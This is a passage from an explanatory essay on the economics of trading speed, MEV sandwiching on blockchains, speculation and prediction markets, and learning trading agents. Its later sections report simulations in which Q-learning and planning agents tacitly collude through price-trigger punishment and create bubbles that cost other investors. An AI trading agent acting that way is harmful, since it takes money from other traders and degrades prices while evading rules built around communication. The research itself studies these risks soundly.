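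Speed can be worth buying if trades are hard to find. When ρ is 0.3 and speed costs 1.6, society does best if 56% of institutions are fast. But all institutions buy speed, because none of them considers the harm it does to the others. In this model, institutions often invest too much in speed and never too little.

Speed costs large and small institutions the same, but large ones can use it in more markets. Small institutions are therefore the first to stay slow, and then the first to leave. This fits the concentration in London, although Biais and colleagues didn't test the model on data. The model also leaves out any benefit to companies that learn from prices. That omission matters little when the advantage is microseconds, but it could matter for slower news.

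### Paying to go first on a blockchain

On a blockchain, trades wait in a pool, often in public view, until somebody gathers a batch of them into the next block and chooses their order. A bot can pay to have its trade go first.

Daian and colleagues (2020), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, documented how bots on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, watched pending trades and outbid each other on fees to trade first. They named the profit available from choosing the order of transactions *miner extractable value*, after the miners who assembled the blocks at the time. They warned that if this value grew large enough, miners might rewrite recent blocks to capture it.

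Some of these profits come from stale prices, as in Chicago and New York. Others come from trading around a particular person's order, which traders call a *sandwich*. Many blockchain exchanges hold a pool of two assets and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and a user sends an order to buy tokens for $10,000. If no one interferes, the user gets 90.9 tokens.

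A bot detects the pending order and buys $5,000 of tokens just before it executes, which raises the price. The user now gets only 82.8 tokens and pushes the price up further. The bot then sells its tokens for about $5,970, a profit of $970 before fees. The user could have limited the loss by setting a maximum price close to the current one, but some orders fail when the limit is strict.

*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025), by Wu, Sui, Thiery and colleagues, provides more recent measurements of the stale-price version. It studies trades that exploit price gaps between ordinary crypto exchanges and exchanges on Ethereum, and estimates that 19 large traders extracted $234 million from about 7.2 million such trades between August 2023 and March 2025. Three of the traders took about three-quarters of that total.

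Paying a fee to whoever orders the trades only transfers money, whereas competing on speed by building a new cable uses up labour and materials. Bidding to trade first can therefore waste fewer resources than competing on speed, even when the user on the other side of the trade loses just as much. Some waste remains because the traders still need fast connections to the ordinary exchanges and staff to run them.

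### From wires to interpretation

AI doesn't change much about a race in which one price follows another. The signal is a number, the right response is obvious, and firms have already built it into hardware. The fastest reaction in the London data took 29 microseconds. A language model that needed a fifth of a second to answer would be about 7,000 times slower and would lose the race.

Written news is different because a trader has to understand it before trading on it. *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, the later version of Biais, Foucault and Moinas's paper, counts fast information processing as speed, along with fast connections. A trader who interpreted the headlines in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study well could profit without a fast connection, though that advantage faded over time.

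An extended version of the Budish model, which Aquilina and colleagues use, helps to show what happens next. It separates jumps that everyone can see coming from those that only one trader understands:

**λ_invest × s/2 = (λ_public + λ_private) × L**

*L* is the market maker's average loss when someone trades against its outdated quote after a jump. Suppose four jumps in ten are private because only one firm can interpret the news behind them. If every firm then gets a model that interprets the news equally well, those four become public. The market maker's losses and the spread stay the same, but the money that used to reward one firm's analysis now goes to whichever firm is fastest.

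So for some kinds of news, firms probably do shift from competing on connection speed to competing on interpretation, and then return to connection speed once they all interpret equally well. How long they compete on interpretation depends on how much their models differ. A firm may also have to choose between a small model that answers at once and a larger one that is right more often, which would make the race partly about accuracy.

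Evidence on how language-model agents perform over milliseconds or seconds is scarce. In February, FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body for financial markets, called the use of advanced AI in these markets "relatively nascent". But in May the ECB, the euro area's central bank, attributed 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithms based on machine learning. That figure is hard to reconcile with the few trading uses in ESMA's survey, even allowing for the survey's gaps, and may describe automated trading of all kinds. Either way, it doesn't show whether a language model could win a race.

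The AFM nevertheless lists agentic AI in high-speed markets among its risks for 2026, along with traders who exploit other people's orders until some of those people leave the market. An agent can contribute to either risk without reacting in microseconds. Before a company reports its earnings, a language model can work out how the share price should respond to each likely result and give the list to a much faster program, which then only has to look up the published number.

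## Profiting from disagreement and from other traders' mistakes

Firms that race to trade against a stale quote agree on what the share is worth. Many other trades happen because people disagree about a share's value, and each side expects to profit from the other's mistake.

Stout (1997), in *Technology, Transactions Costs, and Investor Welfare*, works through such a trade. One investor owns Microsoft shares and thinks they are worth their market price of $100. Another thinks they are worth $105. They trade at $102, and each pays a broker $1. Before fees, the seller expects to gain $2 and the buyer $3. If the price rises to $105, the buyer ends up $2 richer and the seller $4 poorer. If it stays at $100, the seller gains $1 and the buyer loses $3. Either way, they lose $2 between them, although both wanted to trade.

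Perfectly rational people who started from the same beliefs wouldn't trade on a difference of opinion, because the seller would wonder what the buyer knew. Yet investors turned over their combined share portfolio more than twice in 2007, according to a figure cited in *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices* (Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos, 2018). Saving, hedging and market making explain some of that trading, but probably not most of it.

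### A bet that both people want

A bet can make people worse off even if it costs nothing to arrange. Suppose Ann and Carl each have $100 and log utility, like the farmers who could pool their harvests. Ann thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and Carl thinks it has a 20% chance. At even odds, each wants to bet $60, so one will end up with $160 and the other with $40. The table shows how much guaranteed money the bet is worth to each of them for different true probabilities of the event.

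| Chance of the event | Worth to Ann | Worth to Carl |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (Ann's belief) | $121 | $53 |
| 50% | $80 | $80 |
| 20% (Carl's belief) | $53 | $121 |

Without the bet, each has $100. Ann expects to gain $21 because she believes the top row, and Carl expects the same because he believes the bottom one. But their two amounts add up to less than $200 in every row. If Ann is right about the odds, Carl could give her $30, and both would be better off than with the bet.

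### The belief-neutral test

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, turned this reasoning into a test for cases where nobody knows whose belief is right. The test applies one belief at a time to everyone, and repeats this for every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. For Ann and Carl, that means every probability from 20% to 80%.

An allocation (who ends up with what in each situation) is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every one of these beliefs, some other feasible allocation would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The better alternative can depend on the belief, with Carl paying Ann if her odds are right and Ann paying Carl if his are. An allocation is *belief-neutral efficient* if no such alternative exists under any of these beliefs.

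Their main example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that it is natural down, and Bob is 90% sure that it isn't. They have to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser pays the winner $100, and the winner spends $50 replacing the pillow, so each expects to gain $35. Whoever is right, the bet only transfers $100 between them and destroys a pillow, so it is inefficient whichever belief is used to judge it.

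A second version of the test compares two allocations directly, using a chosen way of adding up people's welfare. One allocation is superior if its expected total welfare is at least as high under every weighted average of their beliefs and higher under at least one. If Joe's and Bob's welfare count equally, not betting is superior to betting.

The test is inconclusive when the total gain depends on who is right. Suppose Bob thinks that the pillow contains poison and that removing it would be worth $100 to the public. The bet then creates value if Bob is right and destroys it if Joe is right. The same is often true of a trade that might expose a failing project.

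Trades that mix betting with insurance are easier to rank. Of the two farmers in the earlier example, one will harvest 90 units and the other 10. If each is 80% sure of having the big harvest, they trade only until the lucky one keeps 80 and the unlucky one gets 20. At even odds, that is worth 40 units to each, compared with 30 if they didn't trade and 50 if they pooled everything. If each were 95% sure, they would end up with 95 and 5, which is worse than not trading. So a new market can help or harm the same people, depending on how much risk they have to share and how strongly they disagree.

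Disagreement can also lead traders to pay for useful research. In another example from Brunnermeier and colleagues, one of two traders can pay to learn whether they have a risk to share. When they agree on the odds, this information is worth twice as much to the pair as to the trader who would pay for it, so the trader may not buy it. When they disagree, the trader will pay more, because knowing the risk makes it safer to bet heavily. But heavier betting makes the information less valuable to the pair. A little disagreement can therefore correct underspending on information, while a lot can cause overspending.

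Using the test requires knowing that a trade comes from mistaken beliefs rather than a taste for gambling or a need to hedge. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest ruling out the other explanations. For example, people tend to invest heavily in companies close to their own work and to lose money doing so. Someone hedging would avoid those shares, and someone with better information would make money on them. The test also misses any mistake that everyone shares.

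### Is the test paternalistic?

An obvious objection is that Ann and Carl are adults who both want the bet, which makes it an improvement by economists' usual standard. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss a more cautious standard from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, which counts a trade as an improvement only if everyone wants it and some single belief would justify it for everyone. The pillow bet fails that standard, but so does cancelling it, because both of them want to bet. The standard therefore doesn't rule out the bet either.

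Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their test is paternalistic. They argue that even a libertarian objects to harming others, and each bettor expects to harm the other. By his own odds, Joe expects to gain $35 and Bob to lose $85. This defence seems weak, since Bob agreed to the bet, and one of the three authors disagreed with calling the harm an externality. A better defence is that the test never evaluates one person's choice in isolation, and that they recommend leaving the market alone when the test is inconclusive.

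Stout's argument is harder to dismiss because Stout judges traders by their own goal. Someone who sells shares to buy a boat gets the boat, whatever happens to the price afterwards. People who trade because they think the price is wrong are trying to get richer, but on average they get poorer by the cost of research and commissions. One can accept this and still think nobody should stop them.

*Despite Absolute Information Advantages, All Investors Incur Welfare Loss* (2024) presents a model in which even investors with strictly better information can end up worse off than if nobody had traded.

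Defenders of speculation reply that it makes prices more accurate, but Stout sees no reason to assume that the added accuracy is worth what speculation costs the traders. She also warns that cheaper trading can leave investors poorer. If commissions fall by half and people trade three times as often, they spend 50% more on commissions.

### Who loses money in prediction markets

Some traders are worse than others at judging prices, so they lose predictably when traders disagree. Other traders make a business of trading against them.

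Prediction markets provide unusually good evidence on this. On Polymarket, the largest by trading volume, people trade tokens that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The trades are public, and before fees and rewards, each account's gains come entirely from other accounts' losses.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades totaling $67 billion in volume. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders posted limit orders and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer. About 40% of users made a profit, according to *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an Investments & Wealth Review interview with three of the researchers.

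More than 100,000 Polymarket accounts had each lost at least $1,000 since January 2025, almost twice as many as had gained that much, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. Results are similar in leveraged retail trading, where people speculate with borrowed money. Regulators in several countries have found that most such accounts lose money, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*. Bookmakers often ban customers who keep winning, but Polymarket doesn't, which makes it attractive to professionals.

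One suspected mistake is paying too much for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the *favourite–longshot bias*. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 561 million Polymarket purchases that cost $22.5 billion. Tokens bought for less than 10 cents and held until the market resolved lost 19 cents per dollar spent, while those bought for 90 cents or more earned just under 1 cent.

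The longshot result is fragile, though, because its margin of error includes zero and its sign depends on the averaging method. Longshots lost 6 cents per dollar when every question counted equally, but gained 4 cents when each group of related questions, such as those about each candidate in one election, counted equally. Regular longshot buyers also did no worse than occasional ones, so there doesn't seem to be a stable group of especially bad longshot bettors for others to profit from.

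### Bots and people

A study by Joshua Della Vedova compares bots with people across 222 million Polymarket trades. According to Quantpedia's summary, *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while bots picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. No other group made a profit.

A trader's profit depends on the price paid as well as the accuracy of the prediction. If a token pays $1 when the prediction is right, someone who buys at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses 5 cents per token on average, while someone who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time gains 5 cents. On average, bots entered more than eight days before the market paid out, compared with about three days for casual traders. Della Vedova attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to this earlier timing and the rest to better order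 placement, such as earning the spread instead of paying it.

LeCompte (2026), in *Prediction Versus Execution*, defines a "bot" as any account with more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total. The 73,935 accounts that fit this definition earned an average of about $1,800 each. Some of them may belong to busy humans, and the definition doesn't distinguish AI trading agents from simple programs with fixed rules.

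Della Vedova concludes that bots profit from execution and not from information, but the distinction is partly a matter of definition. A trader who buys at 40 cents shortly before the price rises to 50 has predicted the rise, even if the event never happens. LeCompte (2026) found in *Wisdom of a Few?* that information does matter for a small group. Market makers and skilled traders made up about 3% of 1.72 million accounts but took more than 30% of the profits, and 44% of the skilled traders were still skilled in later data. Della Vedova grouped traders by how much they traded, so the two findings are compatible if a few well-informed people are spread across his groups.

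Informed traders do make prices more accurate. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the researchers from the study of skilled traders reports that prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of companies' earnings results a day ahead, compared with 62% for analysts. These forecasts are still foreknowledge, because the companies would publish the results a day later anyway.

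The bots' $133 million is a transfer, and some of it pays for liquidity. The value of that liquidity depends on why the customer trades. A narrow spread benefits a farmer who uses a weather market to insure a crop, but it only lowers Ann and Carl's cost of entering a bet that will leave them worse off on average.

### Learning to trade against people who ignore prices

Eyster and colleagues study a subtler mistake. Traders they call *cursed* use their own information but ignore what the price reveals about other traders' information.

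Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than usual. Many investors each have a private clue that is correct on average but unreliable, so they sensibly expect only half the increase their clue suggests. None considers that the others' clues also suggest an increase, so the price rises by just $5. Investors whose clues suggest a larger-than-average increase buy from the others, and both sides think they got a good price. Anyone who noticed that prices usually rise only half as much as they should could profit by buying.

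*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), presented at a July conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), examines whether software can learn to do this. Its AI traders use Q-learning and have no private information. Each has to learn from its own profits how much to buy at every price. Under certain conditions, traders that start with different settings all learn the same rule, the best one available to a rational investor who sees only prices. In the example, they learn that when the price is up $5, the asset is worth another $5 on top of that.

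If the market consists of equal numbers of AI traders and cursed investors, the price now rises by $7.50. With the kind of holding cost Pavan and colleagues assumed, and λ equal to 1, each AI trader buys 2.5 units and takes $6.25 from the cursed investors. After paying to hold its position, it keeps about $3. The average cursed investor loses about $9 more than before, because they also bear the cost of a position they would have been better off without.

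The price is now closer to the true value, which helps anyone who takes prices at face value. But it contains no new information, because an observer who understood the pattern could already work out from a $5 rise that the asset was worth $10 more.

The full model adds noise traders and sophisticated investors who have private information and learn from prices. The most sophisticated of these investors always earn more than the AI traders, partly because they expect the AI traders to learn from the price and so trade less aggressively themselves to reveal less of their information.

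Even cursed investors often do better than AI traders. They profit from very good clues despite their mistake, and when clues are very poor, AI traders have little to learn from the price. Noise also makes prices harder to read. In the paper's example, 30% of traders are cursed, 30% are sophisticated and 40% are AI. If the asset's payoff has a standard deviation of 1, cursed investors always do better than AI traders when noise trading has a standard deviation above 0.3. When it is below 0.15, AI traders do better for some range of middling clues.

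AI traders also compete away their own profits. As their number grows, the profit per trader falls to zero, because they all use the same rule and push the price towards its correct level. Meng and Chen (2026) model how quickly this happens. The time it takes for a profit opportunity to halve is

**ln 2 ÷ (θ + δ)**

where θ is how fast the opportunity would fade anyway and δ is the extra speed due to AI trading. δ rises as more investors use AI and as their signals become more alike. If δ equals θ, an opportunity that would have halved in ten weeks does so in five.

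Dou and colleagues compare trading profits in their presentation but don't calculate welfare. *Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) calculates welfare in a market where a Q-learner trades with rational investors who want to hedge. If more of these investors want to sell than buy, the price falls, and the Q-learner learns that buying is profitable. Its purchases help the sellers and hurt the other buyers. Prices become more volatile, but the Q-learner can earn a profit while average investor welfare rises.

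These investors understand how the Q-learner behaves and profit from its lack of sophistication. Cursed investors can't do this, so the welfare result is no reason to expect that they would benefit.

### Would retail investors do better with their own agents?

Robinhood's rival Public has also opened its accounts to agents. It began offering agents that can trade for retail customers on 31 March 2026, according to NiftyTrader.

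The Polymarket evidence suggests some ways an agent could help its owner. It could post limit orders instead of accepting the current price, and refuse to buy a token at 85 cents when that price already reflects the news. It could also advise its owner not to trade, though a broker that earns money from each trade has little reason to encourage that. These ideas are conjecture. Better order placement also can't make the average account profitable, because gains and losses across all accounts still add up to zero before fees.

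*Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia, 2026) describes a system that copied historically profitable Polymarket accounts in real time, with both simulated and real orders, and reports that it was difficult to turn those accounts' records into returns. Early results for agents that choose their own trades weren't encouraging either. *Claude, make me rich* (ftav) describes a trading contest, Alpha Arena, in which leading language models had $10,000 and two weeks to trade American technology shares and lost about a third of the money. However, two weeks is far too short to measure skill, and models have improved quickly.

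There is better evidence that AI could encourage people to trade more. *Equity Prediction Markets* (Lewis, 2026) summarises three laboratory experiments by Joe Croom on investors who used generative AI. Being able to interact with the AI made them more confident in their own ability and more willing to invest, even though it made them worse at processing the information the AI gave them. Croom didn't study agents that trade by themselves, but if the effect carries over to them, people might take on more of the trades that Stout worried about.

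Agents also make predictable mistakes. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed language models irrelevant images before asking them to choose between a safe and a risky asset. Cheerful images increased risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the odds. A trader who knew about such a weakness could profit from it, just as bots now profit from people's mistakes.

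Nobody knows yet what will happen when millions of customers trade with copies of a few models. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the McCombs School of Business, cites research by Lopez-Lira and predicts that funds that build on the same models will converge on the same positions. Retail agents might do the same. They would then rarely bet against each other, but they would all try to buy at once and pay higher prices to whoever was willing to sell.

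Copies may instead disagree because of random variation or differences in what their owners typed. Two of them could then bet against each other with no information behind the bet. The belief-neutral test would be easier to apply to them than to Ann and Carl, because a broker could give both copies the same data, run them many times, and see whether they still disagreed.

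## Collusion, manipulation and instability among learning agents

Some trading profits do harm even when the trading costs nothing. If the few traders who know what an asset is worth all limit their trading, they earn more, and the price stays further from the true value. Goldstein notes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that regulators have generally assumed people can't sustain such an arrangement without communicating. Software that learns from its own profits may be able to sustain one without communicating.

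### How Q-learning works

Most of the evidence comes from agents that use Q-learning. Such an agent keeps its payoff estimates in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action, and each estimate includes later profit as well as immediate profit. After every trade, the agent updates one cell:

**new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)**

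Here α sets how much the latest experience counts, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the estimate for some order is $100, α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.95. The agent places the order, makes $12, and reaches a situation where its best action has an estimate of $90. The new estimate is 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × ($12 + 0.95 × $90) = $99.75. Because the rule includes the estimated value of the next situation, the agent can learn to accept less profit now if that tends to lead to more later.

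The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random, since it would otherwise never correct an estimate that started too low. These random choices are frequent at first and gradually stop. The table contains no information about rivals, including whether any exist.

### Two informed agents in a simulated market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with two Q-learning agents. In each period, traders exchange a new asset that expires at the end of the period. The agents know exactly what it will pay. They trade with noise traders and with investors who ignore the news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price and tries to keep both its inventory and its pricing errors small.

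A simplified version shows why the agents would gain by trading less. The asset is usually worth $100, but this time the agents know it is worth $112. The price starts at $100 and rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy.

| | Shares each agent buys | Price | Profit for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| Cartel | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
| One agent cheats on the cartel | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

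Under competition, neither agent can gain by changing only its own order. As a cartel, both would earn more, but each could then earn even more by cheating.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits move from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

**(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)**

In their main market with little noise, this ratio averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and the agents earned roughly 10% more than they would have under competition. In the simplified version, that means each agent buys 3,500 shares at a price of $107.

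As the noise traders' orders grew, the ratio fell and then rose again. Goldstein later summarized the middle of the range as free of collusion, but in the original study average profits stayed above the competitive level there too. Collusion worked quite differently in quiet markets than in noisy ones.

### Punishment in quiet markets

Each agent sees the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. When there is little noise, the previous price shows whether someone traded more than usual. The agents learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large ones after a big move. Economists call this a *price-trigger strategy* because a price beyond some threshold sets off a punishment.

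To test this, Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more for a single period. That agent earned more than usual and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also disturbed the noise traders' orders. A disturbance of 0.25% of an agent's normal order had no effect on average, while disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off similar bursts of aggressive trading. When the researchers hid the previous price from the agents, collusion disappeared, which is hard to explain unless the agents were using that price to enforce the collusion.

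The agents can learn this without understanding it. Early on, when rivals mostly trade at random, large orders earn the most and get the highest estimates. As the random choices fade, both agents place large orders and drive the price against each other, which lowers those estimates. Eventually, small orders have the higher estimate after a moderate price move. Both agents then place small orders, which causes another moderate move and another good profit, reinforcing the habit. After a big price move, both agents place large orders. This looks like punishment, but they do it only because large orders still have the highest estimate in that situation.

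### Biased learning in noisy markets

When noise traders' orders are large, an agent can learn very little about its rival from the previous price. Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more in such a market, and the other did not react. Yet both agents had settled on cautious orders and earned more than they would have under competition.

Suppose noise pushes the price up or down by $10 in the simplified market. Against a rival who buys 4,000 shares, an agent that also buys 4,000 makes $56,000 or loses $24,000. If it buys only 3,000, it makes $45,000 or loses $15,000. The larger order earns $1,000 more on average, but a few unlucky losses can make the agent estimate that it earns less. The agent then stops placing the larger order, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the agent keeps placing an order it overrates until the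 results bring the estimate back down.

Large orders are more exposed to noise, so the agents drop them more often. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". They also found that making the agents give less weight to future profit reduced collusion in quiet markets but had little effect in noisy ones. This makes sense because only collusion sustained by punishment depends on the agents valuing future profit.

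*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton researchers themselves rule out. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a related argument that some high profits come from each firm's own failure to compete. This argument seems right for the biased agents. A rival with a better learning algorithm could place larger orders and take some of their profit without being punished, so the biased agents' restraint may not last.

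The word "collusion" fits the price-trigger agents better, because each one's restraint depends on how the other would react. The label matters under laws that depend on communication or intent, but other investors lose money in both cases. Dou and colleagues also warn that limiting the agents' memory might prevent the punishment but worsen the learning bias.

### What other investors lose

The agents' profits come from different people in different markets. The table shows average results per period in the simulation's own units, with the market maker close to zero throughout:

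| Market | Each agent | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Much noise | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Extreme noise | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few investors who ignore news | +0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of this profit comes from knowing more than others in the market. In the market with little noise, the agents would have earned about 49 each under competition, so collusion adds only about 5 each.

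The damage to prices is larger. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by how much the informed agents' orders vary compared with those of noise traders. In the simplified market, moving three-quarters of the way to a cartel reduces that measure by 23%, and a full cartel reduces it by 44%. In the simulations, liquidity also fell as collusion increased. The study doesn't estimate the harm to society, which depends on whether anyone uses the price to make a decision. The agents also get their information for free. If they had to pay for it, higher profits might support more research and offset some of the damage.

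### Market makers that learn

The loss is easier to see when the colluding agents are market makers, because a wider spread keeps out people who would have gained from trading. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) let Q-learning agents choose the prices. The agents learned to protect themselves against better-informed customers, but they also charged a markup over the competitive price. In an earlier version of the paper, the markup shrank as more market makers competed.

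The markup was larger when the profit on a single trade was a less reliable guide to how good a price was on average, which is why it was also larger when customers had no private information. The agents keep part of the saving that lower adverse selection should bring to customers. Their spreads also react more to a rise in adverse selection than to a fall, which might help outsiders recognise such agents.

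Dou and colleagues point out that these market makers ignore the past when they set a price. They therefore can't punish a rival for undercutting them, and their markup probably resembles the learning bias more than a price-trigger strategy.

### Agents that plan ahead

The agents described so far only react to what has worked before. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second study by the same three researchers, in which agents also predict how a trade now will affect their opportunities later. These agents trade in a market with *feedback traders*, who buy when the price rises and sell when it falls.

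Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $102. The agents together buy 10,000 shares at an average of $103, which pushes the price past the new value. Feedback traders see the rise and buy too, and the agents sell them the shares at an average of $106. Once the price falls back to $102, the agents have gained $30,000 and the feedback traders have lost $40,000. The people who sold to the agents at $103 are $10,000 better off than if they had kept their shares.

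These transfers add up to zero. The harm to society comes from what people do while the price is wrong, such as lending to a company or starting a project because its shares trade at $106.

Creating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than trading less. When the price is high, each agent has an incentive to sell before the others. And if the bubble never forms, there is little future profit to withhold as punishment from an agent that didn't cooperate. When feedback trading was strong, the simulated agents still learned to create bubbles without communicating, using a more complicated set of price triggers. The model limits how much other traders can bet against a wrong price, so a market with plenty of well-funded sceptics should be harder to manipulate.

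### Losses that sellers leave to others

An agent's profit also does not include the effect of its selling on other people. If the agent sells shares and the price falls, the fall by itself is a transfer from the next seller, who receives less, to the next buyer, who pays less. Society loses if the selling forces somebody to break up an investment that was worth keeping.

This can happen in a fund that lets investors withdraw whenever they like. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper, model a fund with 50 investors who each hold a $1 share. Thirty of them can redeem early and get their dollar back. To pay out $1 at short notice, the fund has to liquidate $1.25 of its investments. If *W* investors redeem, everyone who stays gets

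**2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)**

dollars, where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the investments are doing.

At θ = 0.7, each investor gets $1.40 if everyone stays. If one redeems, that investor gets $1 and the other 49 lose 35 cents between them. An agent that maximises its own return has no reason to count those 35 cents. If all thirty redeem, the twenty who stay get 87.5 cents each, and the total payout falls from $70 to $47.50. In the model, no one receives the missing $22.50, but in a real market some of it would go to whoever bought the fund's assets cheaply.

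According to the theory, everyone should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above 0.77. In between, investors should do whatever they expect the others to do. Anand and colleagues ran this game with thirty Q-learning agents, and then with thirty copies of the language model DeepSeek R1:

| | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| The return is certain | All redeem below about θ = 0.56 and stay above it | Split when θ is between 0.5 and 0.77 |
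| The fund may default | Most redeem, even when θ is high | Almost no change |
| Each has only an imprecise clue about θ | Redeem more often than in theory | Close to the theory |

In the version with default risk, the fund earns a return of $2 per dollar with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return is unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should behave as they did before. The language models calculated the average and behaved the same way as before.

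The Q-learning agents redeemed far too often because of what psychologists call the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth $1.60 on average if everyone stays, compared with $1 for redeeming. The agents' learning rate α is 0.1, so each default lowers their estimate for staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row reduce the estimate from $1.60 to 94 cents, which is less than the $1 from redeeming, so the agent starts to redeem.

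Such a run has a probability of only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. Early in training, a random decision to stay can soon correct the mistake, but later random decisions are rare and the mistake remains. Each agent that redeems lowers the return for those who stay, which pushes their estimates down too.

This is essentially the same bias that made the speculators cautious in noisy markets, where it raised their profits at other people's expense. Here the agents lose too. A default also hits all of them at the same moment, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

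The size of the effect probably depends on the settings. With an α of 0.01, the value in Dou and colleagues' main simulations, it would take 47 defaults in a row to produce the same mistake. A firm that tested its agent carefully might notice the problem and choose a lower α.

The language models had trouble when the right choice depended on what the others did. At θ = 0.55, some copies expected everyone to stay, some assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem, and some planned for the worst case. They all had the same prompt, and the researchers had set the randomness of their answers to zero, but tiny numerical differences still changed their reasoning. The copies became more predictable when each got only an imprecise private clue about θ. Each then expected the others to redeem if their clues were bad enough, and chose accordingly.

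### Do the simulations carry over to real markets?

Goldstein argues that we can learn more about the real world from experiments on algorithms than from experiments on people, because people may act differently in a laboratory, whereas AI agents "do not know the difference". This is true of a Q-learning agent, which takes the same action whenever its table and situation are the same. The argument is less convincing for language models, because some of those in the fund experiment recognised that they were playing a standard type of game from economic theory and used the textbook method to solve it. However, Anand and colleagues got similar results after removing the financial context from the prompt, so recognising the game may not have mattered much.

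A bigger problem is that Dou and colleagues' results apply to a real market only if it also resembles the simulated one. Those results change with the amount of noise, the number of agents and what the agents can see. Goldstein acknowledges there are no data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can check which of these conditions real markets match.

Training time is another difficulty. The agents needed 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, which would take eight months to almost 1,600 years at one period per second, day and night. Firms would have to do most of the training in simulators, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do, so their agents would then meet rivals they hadn't trained with. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which collusion on product prices broke down when agents moved from their training environment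 to the market. That is direct evidence against Goldstein's claim, though agents that kept learning might start to collude again.

The main simulations also have only two informed agents. When Dou and colleagues added more, up to nine, the collusion ratio fell from four agents onwards. But larger groups have more to gain from collusion, because competition reduces their profits more. In the simplified market, nine competing agents would together earn just 36% of what a cartel would. Closing a tenth of that gap would raise their profits by 18%, while two agents that closed three-quarters of their gap would gain 9%. Small groups are also realistic in some markets, as the London speed races showed.

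Critics also say that Q-learning is too simple. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that firms use it to set prices, and reports that Q-learning agents don't collude if they keep making enough random choices. But it isn't clear that more advanced agents would collude less. Dou and colleagues found that giving their agents a longer memory increased collusion in quiet markets. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes agents that replaced Q-learning's table with a neural network and learned to collude faster, but ended up with lower profits. According to Anand and colleagues, the language models that set product prices in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) also learned to collude.

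The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites research which found that margins rose gradually over a couple of years after many stations adopted pricing algorithms, which is consistent with slow learning. So algorithms can probably weaken competition outside a simulator, at least where a few sellers can easily see each other's prices. A similar study of a financial market would require data on when each firm began to use a learning agent, which only the firms have at present.

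## How to tell profit from value when scoring a trading agent

Developers score trading agents mostly by risk-adjusted profit. An agent can earn good profits by colluding or winning speed races, so these scores can't distinguish it from one that makes its market work better.

### The usual scores

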